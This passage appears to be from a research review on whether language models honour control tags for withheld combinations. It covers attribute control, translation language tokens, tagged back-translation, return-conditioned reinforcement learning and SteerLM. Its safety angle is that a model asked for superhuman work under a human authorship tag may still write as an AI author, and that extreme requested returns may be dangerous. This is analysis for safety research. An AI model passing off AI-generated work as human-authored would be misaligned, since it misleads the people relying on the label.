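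One method searches for a code that the model's own classifiers label with the requested attributes. Another trains a small network to predict the average code for each seen combination, then uses it to predict the code for an unseen one. The table shows accuracy on unseen combinations when training left out half of the 40 combinations. Chance is again about 42.5 percent.

| Model | Classifier search | Average-code network |
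|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 48.5% | 55.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion | 50.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 52.8% | 60.5% |

Each row compares results from a single trained model. The classifier search produced codes three to seven times farther from the training codes than the average-code network did, and the generator had never learned to handle such codes. The classifier search also scored within five points of chance on seen combinations. Someone who tested only unseen combinations could have concluded that the model could not combine attributes. A model that reads its tags directly avoids this fault, but testers should still send it seen and unseen requests in exactly the same way.

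The newer design is not clearly better than control codes. At 355 million parameters, the size at which Bing and Shao could match the older comparisons, their method scored 59.5 percent with half of the combinations withheld, compared with 65.3 percent for CTRL. LLaMA-3.2's higher score is probably due largely to a better starting model.

Bing and Shao also checked how well the codes follow an additive pattern. A sum with one term for each attribute explained only 32 to 48 percent of their variation. Adding interactions between attributes gave no reliable improvement, so most of the rest seems to come from differences between reviews with the same attributes. This supports additive combination for these labels. However, the benchmark samples all combinations equally, so its attributes are independent, unlike authorship and quality in a real corpus.

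### Location tags from the start of pretraining

All these models had been trained on huge amounts of untagged text before the experiments began. Mukherjee and colleagues put tags into pretraining itself. They trained their MAPLE models on English-language news, with the web address, country and continent in front of each article. MeCo had shown that web addresses can speed up pretraining, and Mukherjee and colleagues wanted to know whether location tags also change a model's answers.

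Their questions, such as which agency publishes the census, have different answers in different places. They trained models with and without tags, and tested each with and without the location in the prompt. The table gives results on 1,700 pairs for the softer measure of paired switching described earlier, which compares only the scores of the two countries' answers.

| Tags in training | Location in the prompt | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
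|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 6.04% | 21.36% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.78% | 24.13% |

Without a location, the two prompts are identical, so the model cannot change its answer and must score zero. Tagged training added 1.74 points for the smaller model and 2.77 for the larger, the difference between the last two rows. Most of the ability to switch comes from other sources. The prompts name the country in ordinary words, which an untagged model can also use, and tripling the model's size added about 15 points.

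The scores are averages over five orderings of the answer options, but each model was trained only once. Even the best model failed on three pairs out of four. Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary model of about the same size, switched for about 25 percent of pairs when its prompt included the location, although it was presumably trained on much more text. Tagged pretraining therefore has a measurable effect here, but a user could get a similar result from a well-trained untagged model.

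### A missing continent is a missing value

Eight of the MAPLE runs left out a continent, with one tagged and one untagged run for each of the four continents. These models predicted news from the missing continent less well, even with tags. But each run removed all of a continent's text, not just one pair of tag values, so the tagged run without Africa doesn't show whether a model trained on the tag "Africa" could combine it with tags it had not appeared with.

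When Zhang and colleagues removed every story on one topic from the training data, their prefix model wrote on that topic only 22 percent of the time when asked, compared with 97 percent for topics it had been trained on. When they removed only the link between a topic and the length labels, its accuracy fell by only two percentage points.

The three MAPLE tags also offer few pairs to withhold, because a country determines its continent and a web address often reveals the country. Pairing "Japan" with "Europe", for example, would be a contradiction. Adding a topic tag would solve this. An experimenter could then remove education news from Africa but keep African sports news and education news from other continents. The questions already cover eight subject areas, including education and sport.

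Even then, factual questions would be a poor measure, because a model that combined tags well still couldn't name a Ghanaian exam board it had never read about. The experimenter would need to score properties that the model could infer from the remaining articles, such as how African newspapers structure a report. Similarly, a model might infer from authorship tags how a person would present an excellent proof, but it would still need to find the proof.

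### A tag's meaning on new content

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a tag keeps its meaning when it appears with new facts. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of these aliases, such as a statement that "xyz" means Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings and so had no meaning at the start.

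In the first stage of training, the model read definitions of aliases along with questions and answers about them. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other always disagreed. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag defined "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". In the second stage, the model read only definitions of new aliases, all of them correct, with no questions.

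The model then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but consistent across 20 repetitions with different aliases and tags. It first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters in this setup, though a much smaller model trained from scratch on an artificial number task also showed it weakly.

This is a different kind of generalisation from following two tags at once. The test questions had no tags, so the tags had influenced what the model learned from each definition. If the human documents in a corpus are wrong more often than the AI ones, a model could similarly learn to associate the human tag with unreliable text. It might then wrongly apply that association to excellent human work.

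Even when the tags matched the definitions' accuracy in only 95 percent of cases, the model relied more on a false definition with the usually reliable tag than on a true one with the usually unreliable tag.

When the model was asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a third tag it had never read worked better than those with the reliable tag, which complicates this account. The researchers could not explain this, although the reliable tag did better when they merged the two training stages. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than it learned to trust the reliable one.

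### Sentence form tied to subject

A model can also associate an attribute with the wrong feature of the text. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts such as the country a city belongs to or the genre of a book. They wrote each type of fact in its own sentence pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech.

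The instruction-tuned models scored 0.93, 0.92 and 0.94, in order of size, with the usual pattern. When the researchers put the same facts into a pattern from another subject area, the scores fell to 0.42, 0.51 and 0.40, so larger models did not consistently do better. The models also scored at least 0.90 when antonyms replaced key words in the usual pattern, which suggests that they relied more on the form of the sentence than on its meaning.

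Each pattern was paired with only one type of fact, and the theory described earlier predicts that models trained on such a grid will do poorly on new pairings. The models did poorly even though they had seen the same subjects in many forms during pretraining.

The size of the fall is harder to interpret. The patterns deliberately stated that two things were related without naming the relation, so after fine-tuning the pattern was a useful clue to whether the answer should be a country or a genre. A model that gave a genre after the genre pattern was making a reasonable guess.

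Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on ordinary tasks, where the clue should matter less. When synonyms replaced the original wording, OLMo-2 7B's score fell from 0.85 to 0.48 for judging the sentiment of short messages and from 0.61 to 0.46 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the second task, the score of the much larger Llama-4-Maverick fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

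Authorship tags carry the same risk. If nearly all the AI documents in a corpus are chatbot answers with headings and bullet points, the model may learn to associate the AI tag with that layout. Given the human tag, it would then leave out the headings but otherwise write the answer as an AI would. Matching the cells for layout, as well as for subject and length, would guard against this.

### From topic labels to authorship labels

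Fine-tuning tests may make withheld pairs look easier than they are, because of the leakage described earlier. The pretraining data almost certainly included negative reviews in the past tense, even if the experimenter withholds that combination from fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning could also make the task look harder. Bing and Shao trained on 65,000 reviews for 25 passes, which gives a model many chances to memorise the seen combinations. Pretraining covers far more varied text and usually repeats it less. These studies can't show which effect is larger, because none withheld the same pair in both kinds of training. A direct comparison would remove the same documents from two pretraining runs, one with tags throughout and the other with tags only during later fine-tuning.

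The choice of attributes is a bigger obstacle. A reader can check topic, sentiment and length in the text itself, but an authorship tag describes where the text came from, and two identical answers could have different authors. The reviews with 40 combinations include a label for gender, which is closer to describing the writer. Bing and Shao found that control over gender was near chance in their 355-million-parameter model, and they treat it only as a marker of writing style. Human and AI text may differ more clearly than men's and women's reviews do, but the result is a reason not to assume that a label for the writer will work as well as a label for the topic.

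The missing combinations in these tests were also unremarkable. A model has no reason to infer that a negative review in the past tense is mislabelled, but it might infer this about superhuman work with a human tag. It could therefore score perfectly on every benchmark of topics and sentiments and still write superhuman work as an AI would, even under a human tag.

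## Translation models asked for language pairs absent from training

Since 2016, researchers have trained single models to translate among many languages, using a control token to specify the target language. Most training text pairs English with one other language, so these models train on a minority of the possible pairs, but users also request the others. In this data, the source language often predicts the target language, much as superhuman quality would predict an AI author. The topic and sentiment benchmarks had no such correlation.

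### Portuguese to Spanish

Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, put a token before each source sentence to indicate the target language, such as Spanish. No token indicated the source language, so the model had to recognise it from the text. One model was trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. A second was also trained on the two reverse directions. Neither model's training data paired Portuguese sentences with Spanish ones.

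The table gives BLEU scores for translating Portuguese into Spanish. BLEU scores from 0 to 100 how closely short word sequences in the output match those in a reference translation.

| Route | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Unseen direction, model trained on two directions | 21.62 |
| Unseen direction, model trained on four directions | 24.75 |
| Bridged: into English, then into Spanish | 30.91 |
| Model trained directly on Portuguese to Spanish | 31.50 |
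| Four-direction model after a little Portuguese–Spanish training | 31.77 |

The bridged route, which uses only directions that occur in training, scored about six points higher than the better result for the unseen direction. The last model in the table closed that gap with about a tenth as much real Portuguese–Spanish text as the direct model used.

Direct translation was worse between less closely related languages. From Spanish to Japanese, a larger model scored 9.14 BLEU directly and 18.00 through English. Johnson and colleagues also plotted the internal states of the two-direction model and found that the states for many Portuguese-to-Spanish translations formed a cluster separate from those for the trained directions. Translations whose states were farther from those of their trained counterparts tended to have lower BLEU scores (correlation −0.42).

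### Output in the wrong language

With more languages, the token often fails to control the output language. Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*, trained a model on 55 million sentence pairs that linked English with 99 other languages, which left 9,702 directions without training data. When asked to translate French into German, the model copied one sentence in French and translated another into a mix of French and English. This failure, usually called *off-target translation*, is a form of tag neglect.

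In tests on six of the languages, only 36 percent of direct translations were in the requested language, compared with 85 percent of translations that went through English. BLEU was 3.97 for direct translations and 12.98 for those that went through English. The two measures were strongly correlated (0.93), so much of the poor quality came from writing in the wrong language.

Zhang and colleagues increased the network from 110 million to 254 million parameters and added components specific to each target language. The average score for translation from English rose from 19.50 to 23.96, but more than half of the output for unseen pairs was still in the wrong language.

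### How a model learns to ignore the token

In *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trace the failure to the training data. In their account, the token alone should determine a translation's language, and the source sentence alone should determine its meaning.

Suppose a model trains on Spanish, German and French, each to and from English, with all six directions equally common. An English source can lead to any of three languages, so the model has to read the token, which supplies log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Any other source always leads to English, so there the token supplies nothing that the source has not already revealed. Two rules therefore fit the training data perfectly:

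- Write the language that the token names.
- If the source is English, read the token. Otherwise, write English.

On a request for Spanish to French, the first rule gives French and the second gives English. Training has no term that favours the first. To see which rule a model was following, Gu and colleagues estimated how much the source language i reveals about the output language:

I(i; z) = Σ p(i, z) log [p(i, z) / (p(i) p(z))].

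In the six training directions, the mutual information between source language and output language is one bit, because knowing whether the source is English tells you whether the output is. In the model's own output for all language pairs, it rose during training while BLEU on the unseen pairs fell. Given one Russian sentence to translate into Chinese, an early version of the model wrote Chinese, later versions mixed in English words, and the last wrote only English.

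Scores on the trained directions were still improving while this happened, so a developer who used those scores to choose the final model could pick one that had stopped following the token. The result also depended on training settings. One change to the architecture made the model fail completely on unseen pairs, although it did about as well as the other models on trained pairs.

The connectedness condition of Mahajan and colleagues helps explain why data centred on English are a weak guide to language pairs absent from training. In a grid with source languages as rows and target languages as columns, every training cell lies in the English row or the English column. These two groups would connect only through the English-to-English cell, which is empty, so even the additive rule leaves the Spanish-to-French cell undetermined. The three seen cells of the authorship grid, by contrast, are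 connected.

### Remedies and what they recovered

Gu and colleagues tried two remedies. One was decoder pre-training, in which the part of the network that writes the translation first trains with the source sentence blanked out, so the token is the only clue to the target language. In effect, this adds a row to the grid that pairs a blank source with every target language, which connects the two groups.

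The other remedy is back-translation. For Spanish to French, an existing model translates real French sentences into Spanish, and the new model learns to translate that Spanish back into the original French. This provides training examples for the missing language pairs, so they are no longer strictly unseen.

The table gives average BLEU on the pairs without real training text, for parliamentary debates (Europarl), talks (IWSLT) and United Nations documents (MultiUN). The last row shows a full-coverage run.

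| Method | Europarl | IWSLT | MultiUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.4 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| Same model, bridged through English | 31.1 | 22.3 | 33.8 |
| Decoder pre-training | 32.6 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| Back-translation | 33.4 | 24.3 | 37.1 |
| Real text for every pair | 34.4 | 24.8 | 36.8 |

On the UN documents, the model without a remedy more than doubled its score when it translated through English. It already had both skills but failed to combine them when translating directly. Decoder pre-training closed about two thirds of the gap to full coverage on each dataset, and back-translation closed 80 percent or more. A third method, regularisation, penalises the network for representing a sentence and its translation differently. It raised the Europarl average to 31.1, which closed about a third of the gap.

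Back-translation also works with 100 languages. During training, Zhang and colleagues had the model translate each target sentence into a randomly chosen language and learn to translate it back. On untrained pairs, the share of output in the right language rose from 36 to 86 percent and BLEU rose from 3.97 to 10.11, while BLEU on trained pairs fell by about half a point. Most of the gain came within a few thousand training steps.

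Where the language tags go can matter as much as the data. They can go into a translation network's encoder, which reads the source, or its decoder, which writes the translation. In *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021) compared four arrangements of these tags on recorded talks.

| Tags | BLEU, trained pairs | BLEU, unseen pairs | Wrong language |
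|---|---|---|---|
| Target in encoder | 32.30 | 16.00 | 9% |
| Target in decoder | 32.43 | 10.44 | 30% |
| Source in encoder, target in decoder | 32.39 | 7.67 | 49% |
| Source and target in encoder | 32.56 | 1.98 | 94% |

The arrangement that scored best on the trained pairs scored worst on the others, so scores on trained pairs don't show which arrangement handles untrained pairs well. Naming the source language gave the model an easy cue for the shortcut. When Wu and colleagues plotted the model's attention in one example, a target tag in the decoder lost influence after the first few words. Most current language models have only a decoder, so an author tag at the top of a long document might lose influence in the same way. The best arrangement isn't the same for every method, though. *LCS* (2024), which feeds tags to the network differently, did best with the source tag in the encoder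 and the target tag in the decoder.

The simplest remedy is to train on more pairs. *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on 30 directions among six languages with models fine-tuned on only the 10 directions that involved English. On directions absent from fine-tuning, the models trained on all 30 produced far less output in the wrong language. For authorship tags, this suggests adding more author types and quality grades, even if the training data still has no examples of the pair of interest.

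### A tag for machine-made text

Translation research also has a true provenance tag, which marks back-translated data. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, put a special token before every machine-made source sentence and left human-made sentence pairs untagged. A model translating from English to French averaged 32.8 BLEU when trained only on the human-made pairs. Adding untagged back-translations lowered this to 29.2, while adding the same data with the tag raised it to 34.1. Each setting was run only once. The tag let the model learn from the machine-made text while treating it differently from the human-made pairs.

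In normal use, the user leaves the tag out, because the sentences to translate come from people. Caswell and colleagues also added the tag to human-written English, a combination that never occurred in training. The average score for English to German fell from 33.2 to 30.3. The model copied more words from the source, close to the rate in its machine-made training data, and the share of output left in English rose from 1.2 to 2.7 percent. Adding the tag brought out some habits of machine translation that the model had learned along with it.

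They also tagged ten years of back-translated news by year, with a separate token for each year. The model did no better than with a single tag, and each year's tag was only slightly associated with that year's test set. News may differ too little from year to year for a model to learn much from the tags.

In *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020) separated test sentences by origin and added a tag that had marked only machine translations in training. The tag lowered scores on original text by 2.0 to 11.1 points, but it raised scores on sentences produced by human translators in six of eight test sets. Human translations, like machine translations, are simpler and more standardised than original prose, and the model evidently responded to that similarity. A "human" tag could similarly come to mean "reads like typical human prose", which would describe exceptional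 human work poorly.

The sizes of these losses are uncertain, because BLEU measures similarity to a reference that is itself a translation. *On the evaluation of machine translation systems trained with back translation* reports that professional translators preferred the output of models trained with back-translation even on original text, where BLEU scores did not improve.

### Original text on both sides

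*Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (Riley, Caswell and colleagues, 2019) studies the closest parallel to a missing authorship cell. In a pair of matching sentences, at least one is normally a translation, so a corpus has no original English sentence paired with an original French one. Yet a reader who wants a natural translation wants that combination. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise original French, tagged the training pairs accordingly, and then asked the model to translate original English sentences into original-style French.

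The tagged model scored 41.5 BLEU, compared with 43.9 for an untagged model, but French speakers found its output more fluent in 32 percent of comparisons and less fluent in 27 percent, and rated the rest as ties. Its average accuracy rating was also higher, at 4.72 out of 6 compared with 4.51. The raters often disagreed about fluency, and there was no human evaluation for German, where the tags did not improve BLEU.

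The request only partly succeeded. The output used a slightly wider vocabulary, as original French does, but its sentences stayed as close in length to the English as before. Riley and colleagues explain that every training pair had a translation on one side, so the model never learned to restructure a sentence freely. The model carried over word choice, which depends mainly on the French side, to the new combination, but not sentence structure, which depends on both sides together.

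A crude tag can also have the opposite of its intended effect. When the researchers labelled pairs by the ratio of sentence lengths instead of using the classifier, the setting meant to produce original-style French scored 36.2 on original French references, while the opposite setting scored 43.6.

### Large language models still go off target

A large language model usually receives the target language as an ordinary instruction, which it does not always follow. In *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025), the open translation model LLaMAX failed to produce the requested language for more than 99 percent of the sentences it was asked to translate into Turkish and Japanese. GemmaX2, which had the best quality scores in the study, failed for more than 70 percent into Japanese, Czech and Turkish. Quality scores can hide such failures. *How Important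 is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) points out that COMET, a widely used metric, may rate a Russian translation highly when the user asked for Ukrainian.

Other results are better. A prompted model in *Exploring In-context Example Generation for Machine Translation* (2025) never used the wrong language when translating from English to Khmer, and *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp followed translation instructions best among several models. But *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) still treats answering in the wrong language as a fundamental obstacle, and *TLPO* (2026) proposes extra training to reduce it in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Much of this evidence comes from open models far smaller than the leading ones, which may make this error much less often.

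None of these failures is a clean test of an unseen pair, because the pair may have appeared in the training data. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that language models learn to translate partly from bilingual snippets scattered through their pretraining text.

*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) suggests how the error arises. At points where Qwen3-8B was liable to switch language, a wrong-language token ranked first 57 percent of the time, but a right-language token was among the top three 99 percent of the time. The right-language token was available but had too little probability, so blocking tokens from the wrong languages can help. This fix can't work for authorship, because human and AI authors use the same tokens.

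*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) reports that when two models answered correctly in the requested language, the answer had first appeared in another language in the middle layers more than 90 percent of the time. If authorship works similarly, a model given a human tag might still form a superhuman answer as an AI would and change only the wording to fit the tag.

### From target languages to author tags

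In the authorship problem, the quality tag corresponds to the source language and the author tag to the target token. If every superhuman document in training has an AI author, the translation results suggest that a model given the superhuman and human tags together will produce AI-like writing, and may do so more often as training continues. Experimenters should therefore test the withheld pair at many points during training. Leaving the quality tag blank on part of the corpus might help by making the author tag more informative, much as decoder pre-training helps in translation.

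Authorship tags are a harder case than language tags. A program can identify the language of most sentences, and a bilingual reader can check the meaning, but there is no comparable way to check whether a human would have written a particular brilliant proof. A human tag on superhuman work may also look like a labelling error, whereas every unseen language pair is plausible.

The best remedies for unseen language pairs don't transfer well to authorship tags. Back-translation uses machine-generated input but needs real sentences in the target language as output. For work tagged as both superhuman and human-written, the output is missing, and a model that generated it would be training on its own guess. The equivalent of translating through English would be to request superhuman work from an AI author and then have a model rewrite it in a human style. Both steps use familiar tag combinations,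 but the ideas would still come from the AI author that the human tag was supposed to exclude.

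## Models asked for scores never paired with the situation

Some models in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from rewards, read a number that specifies how well to perform, much as translation models read a token that names a language. In *return conditioning*, a model learns to predict an action from the current situation, or *state*, and the *return*, the total reward still to come. Quality tokens apply the same idea to text.

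*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a transformer on records of past behaviour, written as sequences of returns (the total reward still to come), states and actions. Suppose a program wanders at random over a map and loses a point for every step until it reaches its goal. If it once reached the goal three steps after a junction, the record at that junction shows a return of −3, followed by the move it made. A user who wants a short route starts the model at the junction and sets the return to −3. After each move, software updates this target by subtracting the reward just received. The good and bad tokens of Korbak and colleagues work in much the same way, but with only two possible scores.

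In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the model had to pick up a key in one room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. Random moves succeeded 3.1 percent of the time. After training on 10,000 random attempts, the model succeeded 94.6 percent of the time when the user requested success. A model trained only to imitate the successful attempts reached 95.1 percent, so requesting success mainly picked out good behaviour already in the data.

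A user can go beyond the training data in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to request a score higher than any in training, such as 100 when the best recorded attempt earned 80. The other is to request a score that appears in training, but from a starting point where no recorded attempt achieved it. A request for superhuman work under a human tag is the second kind if AI documents in the corpus carry the superhuman tag. If no document carries that tag, it is the first kind.

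### What return conditioning needs from the data

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model learns from unlimited data. In state s with requested return g, it takes action a with probability

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

Here β(a | s) is how often action a follows s in the recorded runs, and the fraction is how often the return was g after that action, divided by how often it was g from s overall. If no recorded run from s earned g, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined.

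Their main theorem limits how far the average return J can fall short of the requested return f in a task of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1:

f − J ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

The coverage α is a lower limit, across every possible starting state, on how often recorded runs achieve the requested return. The error ε is an upper limit on how often an action has something other than its usual result. The target return must also fall by each reward received. If every action has a fixed result and α is above zero, the model achieves the requested return. For a withheld pair, α is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. The connectedness condition for empty cells allowed related cells to fill a gap, but the coverage condition requires recorded runs with the exact return from the exact starting state.

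One of their small examples has the same structure as an authorship grid with a missing cell. It has three places, A, B and C. Some recorded runs start at A, go to C half of the time, and always take the wrong turn there, for a return of 0. The others start at B, pass through C and take the correct turn, for a return of 1. The best plan from A is to go to C and take the correct turn. But the data never pair A with a return of 1, so the formula is undefined when the user requests that return from A. If the user requests 0 instead, the model goes to C half of the time and then takes the wrong turn.

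Raising the target to 1 on arrival at C would fix those runs. It would not help a model whose input also includes its history, because no recorded run came from A and then turned the right way. Dynamic programming, an older approach, solves the problem easily. It learns C's value from the runs that started at B and passes that value back to A.

A neural network might still produce the right action where the formula gives no answer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to get round a wall. They compared a decision transformer with RvS, a simpler network that reads only the current state and the desired score. In an easy version, RvS did almost as well as dynamic programming, while the decision transformer failed completely. The researchers then added training runs that left the same starting area in another direction, and RvS failed too. In the easy version,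 it had copied the usual behaviour from the starting area, which happened to lead it to a place that the training data did pair with the requested score.

The theorem's other condition, predictable results, is also easy to violate. Suppose one action always returns 0.9, while another returns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Only the second action led to a return of 1, so a model asked for 1 always chooses it and averages 0.1. Asking for 0.9 would fix this case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct another in which no requested return helps. Quality tags could cause the same problem if they depend on luck. If forecasts in a corpus were graded by whether they came true, many bold guesses that happened to be right would get the top grade, and a user who asked for that grade might get more bold guesses.

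Long tasks make good returns rare even when every action has a fixed result. In another of their examples, each point of reward on the better route depends on a choice that appears one time in ten in the recorded behaviour. With 20 steps, the return a user would need to request occurs in fewer than one run in 10 billion. Tags on whole documents have a similar weakness, since a long proof is excellent only if every step is right. Tags on single sentences would let a model learn from the good steps of failed proofs, although a proof made of good sentences can still fail as a whole.

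### Mazes with withheld pairs

The most direct experiments on a familiar target in a new setting use places as targets instead of scores. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) trained models to move through a maze from a current position to a goal. They pointed out that *stitching*, or solving a new task by joining parts of separate runs, requires handling combinations of states and goals that never appeared in training.

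An older set of mazes was meant to test this ability, but the researchers found most of its test pairs in the training data. They therefore collected new runs of a ball or a simulated four-legged robot in six mazes. Each run stayed within one region, and neighbouring regions overlapped only slightly. In the test, the model had to produce routes from one region to another, so it had seen the start and the goal, but never in the same run.

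Both the decision transformer and RvS had low success rates on these routes. A program then created the missing pairs. For a training example with state s, action a and goal g, it looked for a position close to g in another run and replaced g with a place that run reached later. The action still led toward the new goal, because the route there passed near the old one. This improved RvS in five of the six mazes. Across ten tasks, including some with camera images, it raised success rates by up to a factor of 2.5.

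The method needs runs that nearly meet, much as back-translation needs real sentences in the target language. An ordinary human essay and a superhuman AI proof have no obvious meeting point where a developer could swap their labels and keep both labels correct.

Training the decision transformer on ten times as much data barely helped, and adding layers had no effect. But the standard model had only three layers, so this is weak evidence about large networks.

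Ghugare and colleagues also examined why the models sometimes succeeded. They drew two tiny maps, prepared two sets of training data for each map, and trained ten decision transformers on each set. They then checked whether changing the state or the goal changed a model's action.

| Training data | Shortcuts that fit the data | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| First map | Ignore the goal (works), or ignore the state (fails) | 3 of 10 |
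| First map, helpful shortcut removed | Ignore the state (fails) | 0 of 10 |
| Second map | Ignore the goal (works) | 10 of 10 |
| Second map, helpful shortcut removed | None | 0 of 10 |

The models succeeded only by ignoring one of the two inputs, so a model can score perfectly on a withheld pair while ignoring the tag. On the first map, identical models trained on identical data also learned different shortcuts, with some learning one and others its opposite.

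Network size mattered more in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025), which trained agents to carry boxes across a grid. These agents learned from their own experience to estimate how useful each action was, instead of imitating records. In one task, training always began with one of three boxes in place, and the test required moving all three. Most methods did nearly as well on the test as in training, and a larger network narrowed the remaining gap.

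In a much harder task, agents that had learned to move boxes into a neighbouring quarter of the grid had to move them to the diagonally opposite one. The best method nearly always succeeded with one box and never with four. Agents often dropped a box too early, which left an arrangement that had never occurred in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues varied the network's size only on the three-box task, so it is unclear whether size would help on this one. A model writing a long document under an unseen pair of tags could similarly drift into text unlike anything in its training data, because each paragraph becomes context for the next.

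Models that imitate records still have this problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the central limitation of decision transformers. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026), a newer imitation method had moderate success on unseen pairs in small mazes but struggled in large ones. Training it on additional goals from a generative model improved its results. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) instead trains the network's internal representation to reflect which places lead to which.

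### Scores above the training range

Chen and colleagues varied the requested return and found that the achieved return followed it closely on every task. In the video game Seaquest, requesting a score higher than the best one recorded led to scores that beat it. The researchers describe this as occasional extrapolation.

Later results are less encouraging. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, requested increasingly high returns from models that controlled a simulated walker. When most of the training runs were poor, RvS improved as the requested return rose to about the best recorded return, then got rapidly worse. RvS stayed steady with better training data, and the decision transformer stayed steady on all three datasets.

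The decision transformer seems to stay steady because it ignores the requested return. It receives the return as a separate token, and Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this token had no effect when its value was unfamiliar. To test this, they merged the return and the state into one input, so that the model could not ignore the return. The new version followed the requested return closely within the training range and quickly got worse above it. A control token at the top of a document is also a separate token, so if a language model writes fluent, sensible text when a user requests an extreme quality grade, the grade may have had no effect.

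To keep excessive requests from hurting performance, they gave more weight to high-scoring runs during training. For RvS, they also raised the stated returns of the best runs by random amounts while still training the model to copy the same actions. The model learned to produce the best behaviour in its training data when given an impossibly high target. Performance on walking and running tasks rose by 18 percent for RvS and 8 percent for the decision transformer, which received only the weighting.

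A developer could treat quality tags similarly, by giving some of the best human documents grades above their real ones. A request for human work of superhuman quality would then probably return excellent human work, which is less than the user wanted but much safer than AI work labelled as human. The relabelling would also add documents with that pair of tags to the training data, so the pair would no longer be withheld.

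Some requested scores are new but can be reached by combining familiar behavior. In one of Ghugare and colleagues' tasks, each recorded run collected one of two keys and earned 1 point. The test requested 2 points, which a model could earn by collecting both keys. Creating additional training pairs improved RvS here too. Other high scores require an action that no run contains. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) treats producing such actions as a separate ability from stitching and finds that decision transformers have little of it.

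Hubinger and colleagues point out that return conditioning lets a user request a specific level of reward instead of as much as possible, and so stay within what the model can do. But the user can also request a level far above anything in training, and they consider decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the starting return above the theoretical maximum to encourage better behaviour. The worst outcome for a simulated walker is a fall, but with a text predictor, an extreme request also makes an AI author more likely.

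### Several scores in one prompt

Language models can also take several scores as input at once. SteerLM first trains one model to grade responses from 0 to 4 on attributes such as helpfulness, then fine-tunes another model to write responses given their grades. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied this method to Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The format is still in use, and Castillo and colleagues gave one of their comparison models a similar list of attributes and levels.

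Users normally want top grades on everything, but examples with such grades can be very rare. If a tenth of responses earned the top grade on any one of five attributes, and the grades were independent, one response in 100,000 would earn all five. Real grades are often correlated, which can make the combination much more common or rule it out.

Fine-tuning on graded responses did not guarantee that the model would match the requested grades. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method has no step that enforces them, and describes SteerLM 2.0 as a correction. The target follows from Bayes' rule:

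P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x),

where x is the prompt, y the response and a the set of grades. The original model writes several responses to a prompt, the grading model estimates how well each one fits the requested grades, and further training moves the writer towards those that fit best. The added data are therefore the model's own responses with new grades. This can fill a rare cell if the model sometimes writes a suitable response by chance and the grader recognises it. For an author tag, the grader would have to recognise superhuman work by a human without ever having read any.

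Conditioning on grades can also damage the writing. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM moved far from its starting model and had very high perplexity, meaning its text had become much less predictable. That version differed from the original SteerLM in several ways, so the failure may not be typical.

Grades can also conflict. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on examples with several reward scores in the prompt, then chose which scores to request based on each user's priorities. They report results close to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which no score can rise without another falling, using about a tenth of the computing time of comparable reinforcement learning. Even on that frontier, earning the top score on everything may be impossible. If a fully helpful answer to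 a question would be harmful, no response deserves top grades for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a model that misses one of them has not failed to combine its tags. Before counting a missed grade as a failure, an experimenter should look for at least one real response that earns all the requested grades.

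## What large pretrained models show about composing and about tags

The experiments described so far mostly used small models and training data arranged for the purpose. Large pretrained models were trained on trillions of tokens, but nobody chose which combinations to leave out. Researchers have still studied how these models combine features, respond to dates and recognise authors.

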